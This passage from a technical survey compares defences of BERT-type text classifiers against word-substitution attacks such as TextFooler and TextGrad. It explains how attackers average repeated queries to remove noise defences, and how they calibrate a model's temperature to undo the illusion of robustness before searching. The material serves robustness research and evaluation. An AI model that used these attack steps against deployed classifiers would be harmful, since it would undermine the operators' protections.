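Here v is a random number that averages zero, and it varies more when the noise is larger. In the earlier invented review, "superb" had an importance of 0.26 and "gripping" 0.15, so noise of about 0.1 could easily reverse their order. In one of Hoang and colleagues' examples from AG News, the word with the highest score changed from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

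An attacker can remove most of AdvFooler's noise by sending each text several times and averaging the answers. Hoang and colleagues tried this with TextFooler on AG News. The repeated queries used up the normal query limit, and accuracy rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times as many queries allowed, accuracy fell to 41.0%, which is 4.2 points above the undefended model's score under the ordinary attack, a gap about the size of the sampling margin. Most of AdvFooler's gain on AG News therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about the noise or not having enough queries to average it out.

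Noise-based defences such as AdvFooler are still attractive because they need little computation. Classifying the IMDB test set took 75 seconds with undefended BERT or FreeLB, 77 with AdvFooler and 100 with TMD, compared with 1,752 for RanMASK and 1,772 for SAFER. Noise also adds to the protection from training. FreeLB and AdvFooler together kept 63.2% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 49.9% for FreeLB alone, though the attacker in that test did not average the results of repeated queries.

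### FreeLB++ in other hands

Three groups have tested FreeLB++ as a rival to a new method. One of them is Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*; the other tests are in the prompt-tuning paper and in Formento and colleagues' work. All used BERT-base and a similarity limit of 0.84, but their settings for FreeLB++ and for the share of words the attacker could change were different. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler:

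| Dataset | Study | Word limit | Steps | Undefended | FreeLB++ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Li and colleagues | 30% | 30 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 32.4 |
| AG News | Formento and colleagues | 30% | 30 | 30.4% | 52.8% | 22.4 |
| AG News | *Model-tuning Via Prompts* | 30% | 10 | 37.5% | 43.5% | 6.0 |
| IMDB | Li and colleagues | 10% | 10 | 10.3% | 45.3% | 35.0 |
| IMDB | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 10% | 10 | 30.7% | 39.5% | 8.8 |
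| IMDB | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 10% | 30 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 19.1 |
| IMDB | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 10% | 50 | 30.7% | 50.2% | 19.5 |
| SST-2 | *Model-tuning Via Prompts* | 10% | 10 | 38.3% | 42.2% | 3.9 |
| SST-2 | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 15% | 10 | 32.8% | 41.9% | 9.1 |
| SST-2 | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 15% | 30 | 32.8% | 45.6% | 12.8 |
| SST-2 | Formento and colleagues | 30% | 30 | 11.4% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
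| MR | Formento and colleagues | 30% | 30 | 13.8% | 16.4% | 2.6 |

On AG News and IMDB, the gains in later studies range from about a sixth to two thirds of those in the benchmark. The number of steps is one reason. With 30 steps, Formento and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy on AG News as Li and colleagues, while the prompt-tuning paper used ten steps and gained much less. On IMDB, however, ten steps added 35.0 points in the benchmark and only 8.8 for Zhu, Gu and colleagues, possibly because the two groups used different step sizes and so trained on shifts of different lengths.

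FreeLB++ also gained less on short texts. In an average SST-2 sentence, the attacker can change one or two words under a 10% word limit, two or three under 15%, and about five under 30%. The undefended score falls from 38.3% to 32.8% to 11.4% as the limit rises. FreeLB++ added little when the attacker could change about five words, and its gain on MR is within the sampling error for the 500 reviews that Formento and colleagues attacked.

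Zhu, Gu and colleagues also reran plain FreeLB, which allows a direct comparison with FreeLB++. On IMDB under TextFooler, FreeLB scored 34.6% and FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored 49.8%, a clear lead. On SST-2 the scores were 42.7% and 45.6%, a difference within the sampling margin, and FreeLB scored slightly higher under the other two greedy attacks. FreeLB++'s larger shifts did help on SST-2 against a particle-swarm attack, where the undefended model scored 23.9%, FreeLB 27.8%, and FreeLB++ with 50 steps 38.4%. A comparison that uses only greedy attacks may therefore understate the benefit of larger shifts on short texts.

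They also tested Li and colleagues' finding that too many steps do harm. On SST-2, going from 30 to 50 steps lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0% and left accuracy under TextFooler unchanged. On IMDB, nothing changed much.

### Which defences stayed behind FreeLB++

On AG News, InfoBERT scored 19.7 points below FreeLB++ in the benchmark, but only 3.6 points below it in Formento and colleagues' tests, where the sampling margin is about 6 points. Formento and colleagues had to retune InfoBERT to get this result. They started with the TextDefender version, which combines InfoBERT's two extra terms with gradient steps on the embeddings. Training with its original step size of 0.00002 did not produce a robust model, so they raised the step size to 0.1, the highest value that the InfoBERT paper recommends, and the number of steps from three to seven.

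If the steps have a fixed length, as in FreeLB, three steps of 0.00002 can move a text's embeddings by at most 0.00006, a negligible distance, while seven steps of 0.1 can move them by up to 0.7. If Li and colleagues used the smaller value, InfoBERT's modest result in the benchmark is partly due to that setting, much as PGD-K's last place was due to its small radius.

Augmentation also nearly caught up with FreeLB++ on AG News. It trailed by 12.9 points in the benchmark, but by only 1.2 points (51.6% against 52.8%) in tests by Formento and colleagues. Their setup favours augmentation because they made the added texts with TextFooler, the same attack used in that test. Under PWWS, FreeLB++ led by 73.8% to 66.4%. On IMDB, Zhu, Gu and colleagues found augmentation far behind, at 34.6% against 49.8%, which fits its poor results on long reviews in the benchmark.

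The benchmark did not include A2T, but Formento and colleagues tested it. It raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 30.4% to 41.6%, a smaller gain than augmentation or FreeLB++ gave. It brought no improvement on MR, and Yoo and Qi themselves had found the same on short reviews.

The results for ASCC and DNE are the hardest to reconcile with the benchmark. Both defences beat the undefended model there, by 9.1 and 17.7 points. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues ran them with Li and colleagues' code, the defences scored 22.2% and 14.9% on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 30.7% for the undefended model. Their clean accuracy was also about 5 points below that of undefended BERT, so the training may have gone badly.

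### Three methods that claim to beat FreeLB++

Zhu, Gu and colleagues designed geometry-aware training to get the benefit of large embedding shifts in fewer steps. The developer first attacks the training texts with word swaps, undoes the last swap in each successful attack, and then shifts the embeddings of the resulting texts. In the earlier invented example, undoing the last swap gives "A gripping story with sumptuous acting", which the classifier still rates positive with a probability of 0.64. Such a text lies close to the decision boundary without crossing it, so a short shift is enough to reach it.

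An experiment that trained classifiers only on altered SST-2 sentences shows why the last swap matters. The classifier trained on fully attacked sentences got about 15% of ordinary test sentences right. Random guessing would give about 50%, so it had learned to label many of them in reverse. When the last swap in the training sentences was undone, accuracy was about 93%.

The full method trains on three versions of each example: the original text, the original with shifted embeddings, and the altered text with shifted embeddings. With one shifting step, it matched 30-step FreeLB++ on SST-2 under TextFooler (45.8% against 45.6% accuracy) and beat it on IMDB (58.3% against 49.8%). Without the altered texts, one step raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextBugger only from 38.5% to 39.6%. The full method still requires attacking the whole training set once, but the altered texts can be reused.

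*Model-tuning Via Prompts* changes the output layer. The developer adds a phrase such as "This movie is" and a mask symbol to the text, then trains the model to fill the mask with a word that stands for the label, such as "great". BERT did the same kind of task in pretraining, so this avoids adding a new layer with random starting weights. The system repeats this with four phrases and averages the scores.

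On AG News under TextFooler, this gave BERT 46.3% without any shifted embeddings, against 43.5% for ten-step FreeLB++. Adding one shifting step raised BERT's score to 53.7%. Part of the advantage comes from averaging over the four phrases. On BoolQ with RoBERTa, the four together scored 42.9%, but each one alone scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, about the same as FreeLB++ at 37.2%.

The paper's BERT-Attack results come from a much weaker attack than the benchmark's. The paper allowed only 100 queries per text. Ranking the words of an average news item takes about 45 queries, which leaves enough to try substitutes for only one or two words. Undefended BERT therefore kept 78.1% accuracy under attack on AG News, compared with 27.2% in the benchmark.

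To check what the successful attacks had done to the text, the researchers also showed machine-learning graduate students 167 BoolQ passages that TextFooler had altered to fool the best RoBERTa model, along with 83 unaltered ones. The students answered 74% of the altered questions correctly and 85% of the unaltered ones. In 47% of cases, the text was either obviously manipulated or no longer had its original answer. Accuracy under attack therefore probably understates the robustness of every model in these tables.

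Formento and colleagues' method, SemRoDe, pulls BERT's vectors for altered texts towards its vectors for ordinary ones. They attack 10% of the training texts once, before the main training, and then minimise:

L = L₀ + λ · D(H, H′)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, H is the set of BERT's output vectors for the original texts in a batch, H′ is the set for the altered texts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D measures the distance between the two sets, which in its simplest form is the squared distance between their averages. If the averages are (1, 2) and (1.3, 1.6), D is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Training only has to match the two groups as a whole, not each altered text with its original.

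SemRoDe scored 69.4% on AG News under TextFooler, 40.2% on SST-2 and 39.0% on MR, which is 16.6 to 23.4 points above FreeLB++. Formento and colleagues trained these models on texts made with TextFooler, but training on texts made with BERT-Attack worked about as well against TextFooler. On AG News, the model trained on texts made with PWWS scored only 35.0% under TextFooler, compared with 30.4% for undefended BERT, and did worse than undefended BERT against PWWS itself.

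Formento and colleagues also tested how SemRoDe depends on the benchmark's limit of 50 candidates per word. On MR, raising the limit to 100 lowered undefended BERT's accuracy from 13.8% to 12.0%, and SemRoDe's from 39.4% to 32.6%. So a limit that has little effect on attacks against an undefended model can still protect a defended one. Replacing TextFooler's ranking step with a plain greedy search had a larger effect, lowering SemRoDe's accuracy on MR to 27.4%.

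In all three of these studies, the new method beat FreeLB++, but its inventors ran the comparison, so their choice of settings for the rival methods matters. Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested FreeLB++ with three different numbers of steps, and Formento and colleagues retuned InfoBERT. The prompt-tuning paper tested FreeLB++ only with ten steps, which the other two studies suggest is a weak setting. Hoang and colleagues' results are less open to the suspicion that they favoured their own method, because AdvFooler lost to RanMASK on AG News and to SAFER on IMDB.

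### Fixed texts and more datasets

One way to remove the differences between attacks is to give every model the same altered texts, as AdvGLUE (2021), an adversarial version of GLUE, does. Two laboratories that test the same model on a fixed set should get the same score, which is not true of the studies above. But a fixed set can make a defence look much stronger than a direct attack would, a weakness Si and colleagues found in saved attack texts.

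Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark also uses direct attacks, but covers more data and models, with six datasets and several BERT-type language models. Training on shifted embeddings did poorly. On SST-2 under TextFooler, undefended BERT kept 6.6% accuracy, while models trained with PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT kept between 8.6% and 10.7%. If Wang and Lin attacked all 1,821 test sentences, the sampling margin is under 2 points, so the gains are probably real but very small. Zhu and Rao's gain for FreeLB on SST-2 was similarly small.

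Their default settings are five steps of 0.03 with a maximum length of 1. Apart from the small starting shift, the embeddings can then move by at most 0.15, far short of the maximum. Wang and Lin do not say so, but this implies that they tested the older methods with modest shifts and did not test FreeLB++ with its 10 to 30 steps.

The small shifts explain FreeLB's result better than they explain PGD's, because a radius of 0.1 was enough for PGD in Li and colleagues' experiment on AG News. SST-2's short sentences are probably another reason, since even 30-step FreeLB++ added only 5.4 points there in Formento and colleagues' tests. In 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues used different FreeLB settings from Wang and Lin's, so the two studies did not test quite the same defence.

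## Attacks that first correct the model's confidence

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack all choose their swaps by measuring changes in the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier's confidence stays near 100% whatever the swap, these attacks have almost no information to guide them, and the classifier can look robust while remaining easy to fool. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that some training procedures produce such classifiers by accident, and that an attacker can undo the effect by correcting the confidence before starting the search. Majority voting also hides changes in probability from the attacker, but developers choose it knowingly.

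### How extreme confidence hides the attacker's signal

A logit is the raw score for one label that goes into softmax. Dividing all the logits by a number T, the temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

An ordinary classifier uses T = 1. With two labels, only the gap between their logits matters, and the formula becomes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)). The table applies three temperatures to invented logits for the earlier example review:

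| Text (invented) | Logits, positive and negative | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping story with superb acting | 2.00, −1.20 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.5000008 |
| A story with superb acting | 1.15, −0.30 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5000004 |
| A gripping story with acting | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5000002 |
| A gripping story with sumptuous acting | 0.50, −0.08 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5000001 |
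| A poignant story with sumptuous acting | 0.10, 0.38 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.4999999 |

For the full review the gap is 3.2, which gives a probability of 0.96 at T = 1. At T = 0.01 the gap becomes 320, and the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. The same happens to the next three texts, so, as with unanimous votes, a greedy attacker never reaches the last text, which would have flipped the label at any temperature.

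Raina and colleagues tested this on an undefended DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They divided all its logits by the same positive number, chosen to raise its average confidence to 99.98%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, but the model was no more robust. This scaling never changes which label scores highest, so the scaled model gives every text the same label as the original.

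They also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review for the two models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.29.

The same scaling raised BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 21.0% to 45.8%, and DeBERTa's accuracy on AG News from 31.6% to 84.8%. Extremely low confidence (50.00007% on average) had a weaker effect. Accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose only to 21.0% under TextFooler, but from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug, which only misspells words.

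### Two ways to correct the confidence

Clean-data calibration needs a set of labelled, unaltered texts and the model's logits for them. The attacker picks the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood:

Tₐ = the T that minimises Σ −log p(correct label; T)

Suppose an overconfident model gives each of these texts a gap of 320 and is right 89% of the time. The sum is smallest when the model's confidence is also 0.89. That requires a gap of 2.09, so the temperature is 320 / 2.09, or about 153. At that temperature, the first three texts in the table have probabilities of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.64, and the attacker can again see that "superb" matters more than "gripping".

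The attacker runs the search on the corrected model, then sends the altered texts to the original one. Any text that fools one model also fools the other, because both assign the same label to every text.

The other correction, adversarial temperature optimisation, searches directly for the temperature at which the attack lowers the model's accuracy most. The attacker runs DeepWordBug on validation texts at one temperature, measures the accuracy, and repeats this at other temperatures, narrowing the range each time. The search relies on accuracy having a single low point as the temperature changes, which was roughly true in Raina and colleagues' tests. It takes much longer than the first correction because each temperature requires a complete attack, and a commercial service might notice so many similar queries.

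Both methods require the logits. An attacker who receives only a probability that the service has rounded to 1 cannot recover them. The corrections are therefore most useful to researchers testing their own models, who can always read the logits.

Raina and colleagues also tried attacking an undefended model and reusing the altered texts on the target, which doesn't require the target's logits. This worked much less well than calibrating the target and attacking it directly. One overconfident model kept 52.5% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool undefended DeBERTa, compared with 18.4% under the direct attack.

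### What the correction removed

Raina and colleagues trained PGD, FreeLB and ASCC in the usual way, and then trained several models with an extra step that normalises the gradient of the parameters. These are the accuracies under TextFooler for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over repeated runs:

| Training | Without correction | After clean-data calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
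| Augmentation with DeepWordBug texts | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradient | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, normalised gradient | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC, normalised gradient | 54.3% | 15.1% |

PGD with the normalised gradient appeared to triple the model's accuracy under attack, but calibration removed the whole gain. Calibration did not change the results for the usual versions of PGD, FreeLB and ASCC, so their gains, though small, were genuine.

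The corrected results for ASCC with the normalised gradient are doubtful because they match those for ordinary ASCC to two decimal places under all four attacks, including the spread between runs. Two separately trained models would not match this closely, so Raina and colleagues probably copied the figures. The PGD and ordinary rows don't have this problem.

Clean-data calibration did not work on the model with extremely low confidence, which scored 21.9% afterwards. The temperature search brought it down to 17.8%, the same as the undefended model. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration struggles here because the right temperature must lie between 0 and 1, a narrow range for gradient descent to find. They also tried Platt scaling, a calibration method that can change the order of the logits. The same model then looked far more robust, at 70.3%, so a badly chosen correction can exaggerate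 robustness further.

### Two different normalisations

FreeLB and PGD also divide a gradient by its length at each ascent step, but that is the gradient for the shift in the embeddings. The step that Raina and colleagues blame comes later, when the procedure updates the classifier's parameters θ:

update direction = −∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

Researchers came across this extreme confidence in Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that combines the parameter gradients from several shifted versions of each text and had shown promising results on images. On Rotten Tomatoes, it made DeBERTa almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction.

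Many developers use gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient only if its length exceeds a threshold. A gradient of (0.003, 0.004) has length 0.005, so clipping at 1 leaves it unchanged, while normalisation scales it up 200 times to (0.6, 0.8). When Raina and colleagues replaced normalisation with clipping in the Danskin method, average confidence on attacked texts fell from 99.91% to 86.12%, close to the undefended model's 86.04%.

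They do not explain why normalisation has this effect. A likely reason is that the gradient normally shrinks once the model classifies most training texts correctly, so a batch of easy texts changes the model little. Normalisation gives that batch as much weight as a difficult one, and the model can lower its loss on easy texts only by pushing their logits further apart.

### Training at a high temperature

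Raina and colleagues then asked whether a temperature could bring a real gain if they applied it during training. Their method, which later work calls training-time temperature scaling (TTSO), divides the logits by a large T in the training loss and removes the division when the model is in use. At T = 200, a model needs a logit gap of about 590 to reach 95% confidence during training, so it learns to produce very large gaps. These are the results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes after clean-data calibration:

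| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 26.8% |
| 2,000 | 86.4% | 25.0% |

The best result, at T = 200, is 8.0 points above ordinary training, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points. Without calibration the same model scored 56.6%, so about four fifths of the apparent gain came from extreme confidence. Once the temperature is back at 1, a logit gap of 590 gives a probability of 1.

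The real gain depends on the dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT improved from 21.0% to 27.1% with T = 100. On AG News, DeBERTa fell from 29.5% to 23.5% with T = 20 when trained on the full training set, but rose from 32.3% to 38.3% with T = 10 when Raina and colleagues used only about a tenth of the training texts, and they don't know why.

On Rotten Tomatoes, combining embedding shifts with high-temperature training did not improve on high-temperature training alone. FreeLB with T = 200 scored 25.2% and PGD with T = 200 scored 24.6%, against 26.8% for the high temperature alone. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

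Raina and colleagues think larger gaps between logits make it harder for an attacker to change the predicted label. That cannot be the full explanation, since multiplying every logit by 100 also widens the gaps without changing any predicted label. They also mention that a high temperature may flatten the loss, and leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

### The same defence in the 2025 benchmark

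High-temperature training improved accuracy under attack far more in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark than in Raina and colleagues' tests. Wang and Lin trained DeBERTa at T = 10 and attacked it with TextFooler on MR (another name for the Rotten Tomatoes dataset). Accuracy under attack rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 37.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for Raina and colleagues at the same temperature.

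Wang and Lin do not describe correcting the model's confidence before the attack. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings. They cite Raina and colleagues on the illusion of robustness and attribute TTSO's success to its ability to counteract that illusion, but Raina and colleagues found instead that a model trained at a high temperature shows the illusion unless the evaluator calibrates it. Wang and Lin's gain of 37.9 points is almost the same as the 37.8 that Raina and colleagues measured at T = 200 without calibration.

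The query counts fit this explanation. Under TextBugger, a DeBERTa model trained with label smoothing (softened labels such as 0.9 and 0.1) kept 45.3% accuracy, and the attacker needed 52 queries per text. The TTSO model kept 56.8%, and the attacker needed 118. When the attacker sees a swap lower the model's confidence, it keeps the swap, and after a few of these the limit on sentence similarity rules out most other candidates before the attacker queries the model with them. If the attacker sees no change, it keeps restoring the original word, so the limit rules out few candidates and the attacker has to query nearly all of them.

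This evidence is indirect, because Wang and Lin do not report how confident their models were. If they also kept the temperature of 10 during testing, the confidence would have been closer to normal and most of the gain might be real. The two studies also seem to have used different versions of DeBERTa, and Raina and colleagues combined the high temperature with normalised parameter gradients.

Wang and Lin's own variant, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature for each text:

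T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels it can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to matter. The variant's lead over TTSO on MR, 49.4% to 47.8%, is well within the sampling margin of about 4 points. The paper also states in one place that uncertain texts get a lower temperature, but the formula gives them a higher one.

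High-temperature training ranks first in almost every comparison in that benchmark and adds only about 10% to the training time, while PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2. That saving holds whatever the attack, but the lead in robustness needs to be retested with calibration, which might reduce it to a few points on short reviews and to nothing on AG News.

### Attacks with a better search

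Calibration restores the signal for a greedy attacker, but the attacker still makes one swap at a time. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, built an attack that works on the whole text at once. It requires full access to the model, including its gradients:

1. A language model such as BERT proposes substitutes for every position. The attack filters out known antonyms.
2. The attack gives each position a probability of being changed, and each substitute a probability of being the one used.
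3. It draws 20 complete texts according to these probabilities, runs them through the classifier, and uses the average gradient to adjust the probabilities. It repeats this 20 times.
4. It draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it starts again, up to ten times.

TextGrad's objective combines a penalty for unnatural wording with the gap between logits:

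loss = max( Z_original − largest other Z, 0 )

Z stands for a logit. Even when the model is extremely confident, removing a word can still change the gap between logits. At T = 0.01 in the invented example, removing "gripping" leaves the probability at 1, but the gap falls from 320 to 145.

Hou and colleagues trained defended versions of BERT-base with Li and colleagues' code, then attacked them on SST-2 with TextGrad and several other attacks. One of these was BBA, a black-box attack that takes its substitute words from the same source as TextFooler but uses the results of earlier queries to predict which combination of swaps to try next. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The TextGrad figures for the four defences are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

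| Training of BERT-base | TextFooler | BBA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 74.3% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| FreeLB | 72.0% | 83.6% | 92.2% |
| InfoBERT | 80.2% | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| ASCC | 83.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

FreeLB cut TextFooler's success rate by 10.8 points, but BBA's by only 2.4. Since the two attacks draw on the same substitutes, most of FreeLB's benefit on this dataset came from misleading TextFooler's greedy search. PGD kept more of its benefit against BBA, cutting TextFooler's success rate by 8.5 points and BBA's by 7.0.

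Under TextGrad, undefended BERT kept 6.0% accuracy, FreeLB 7.3% and PGD 10.2%. If Hou and colleagues attacked all 1,821 test sentences, only PGD's gain exceeds the sampling margin. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, TextGrad succeeded more often against four of the six defended models, including augmentation and MixADA, than against the undefended one.

TextGrad improves the search but also departs from the benchmark's rules. Its substitutes come from a language model, as in BERT-Attack, and Hou and colleagues list no limit on sentence similarity, so some of the altered texts may have changed meaning. To separate the effect of the substitutes from that of the search, they ran a greedy search with TextGrad's substitutes on undefended BERT. It succeeded on 87.8% of texts, about halfway between TextFooler's 82.8% and TextGrad's 93.5%.

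Training BERT on texts altered by one attack helped mainly against that attack. A model trained on TextFooler's altered texts kept 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler but 16.0% under TextGrad. One trained on TextGrad's texts kept 50.6% under TextGrad and 33.9% under TextFooler, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 93.1% to 80.4%.

### FreeLB++ under these checks

No published study appears to have corrected the confidence of a FreeLB++ model before attacking it. Li and colleagues (2021) did not calibrate any of their models. Raina and colleagues tested FreeLB with the same short shifts as Wang and Lin, five steps of 0.03, rather than the 10 or 30 steps of FreeLB++.

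There is some reason to expect FreeLB++ to pass. Training on shifted embeddings does not make a model extremely confident by itself: average confidence on attacked texts was 87.3% with PGD and 86.0% with ordinary training. More ascent steps also reduced the illusion in the Danskin method. These are its accuracies under PWWS on Rotten Tomatoes, where undefended DeBERTa scored 20.4%:

| Ascent steps | Without correction | After calibration |
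|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |

With more steps, the apparent gain shrank while the real gain grew. However, the results varied widely between runs, and the Danskin method differs from FreeLB++.

A check matters most on AG News, where FreeLB++ made its largest gain over plain FreeLB and where rescaling the logits of an undefended model added 53 points. The check would only require fitting one temperature on unaltered validation texts and running the same attack again.

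Hou and colleagues removed the projection from FreeLB, as FreeLB++ does, but used two steps of 0.1 on SST-2, which allows a shift of only 0.2 from the starting point. Their results therefore also do not show whether FreeLB++, with its larger shifts, would hold up against the search-based attacks BBA and TextGrad.
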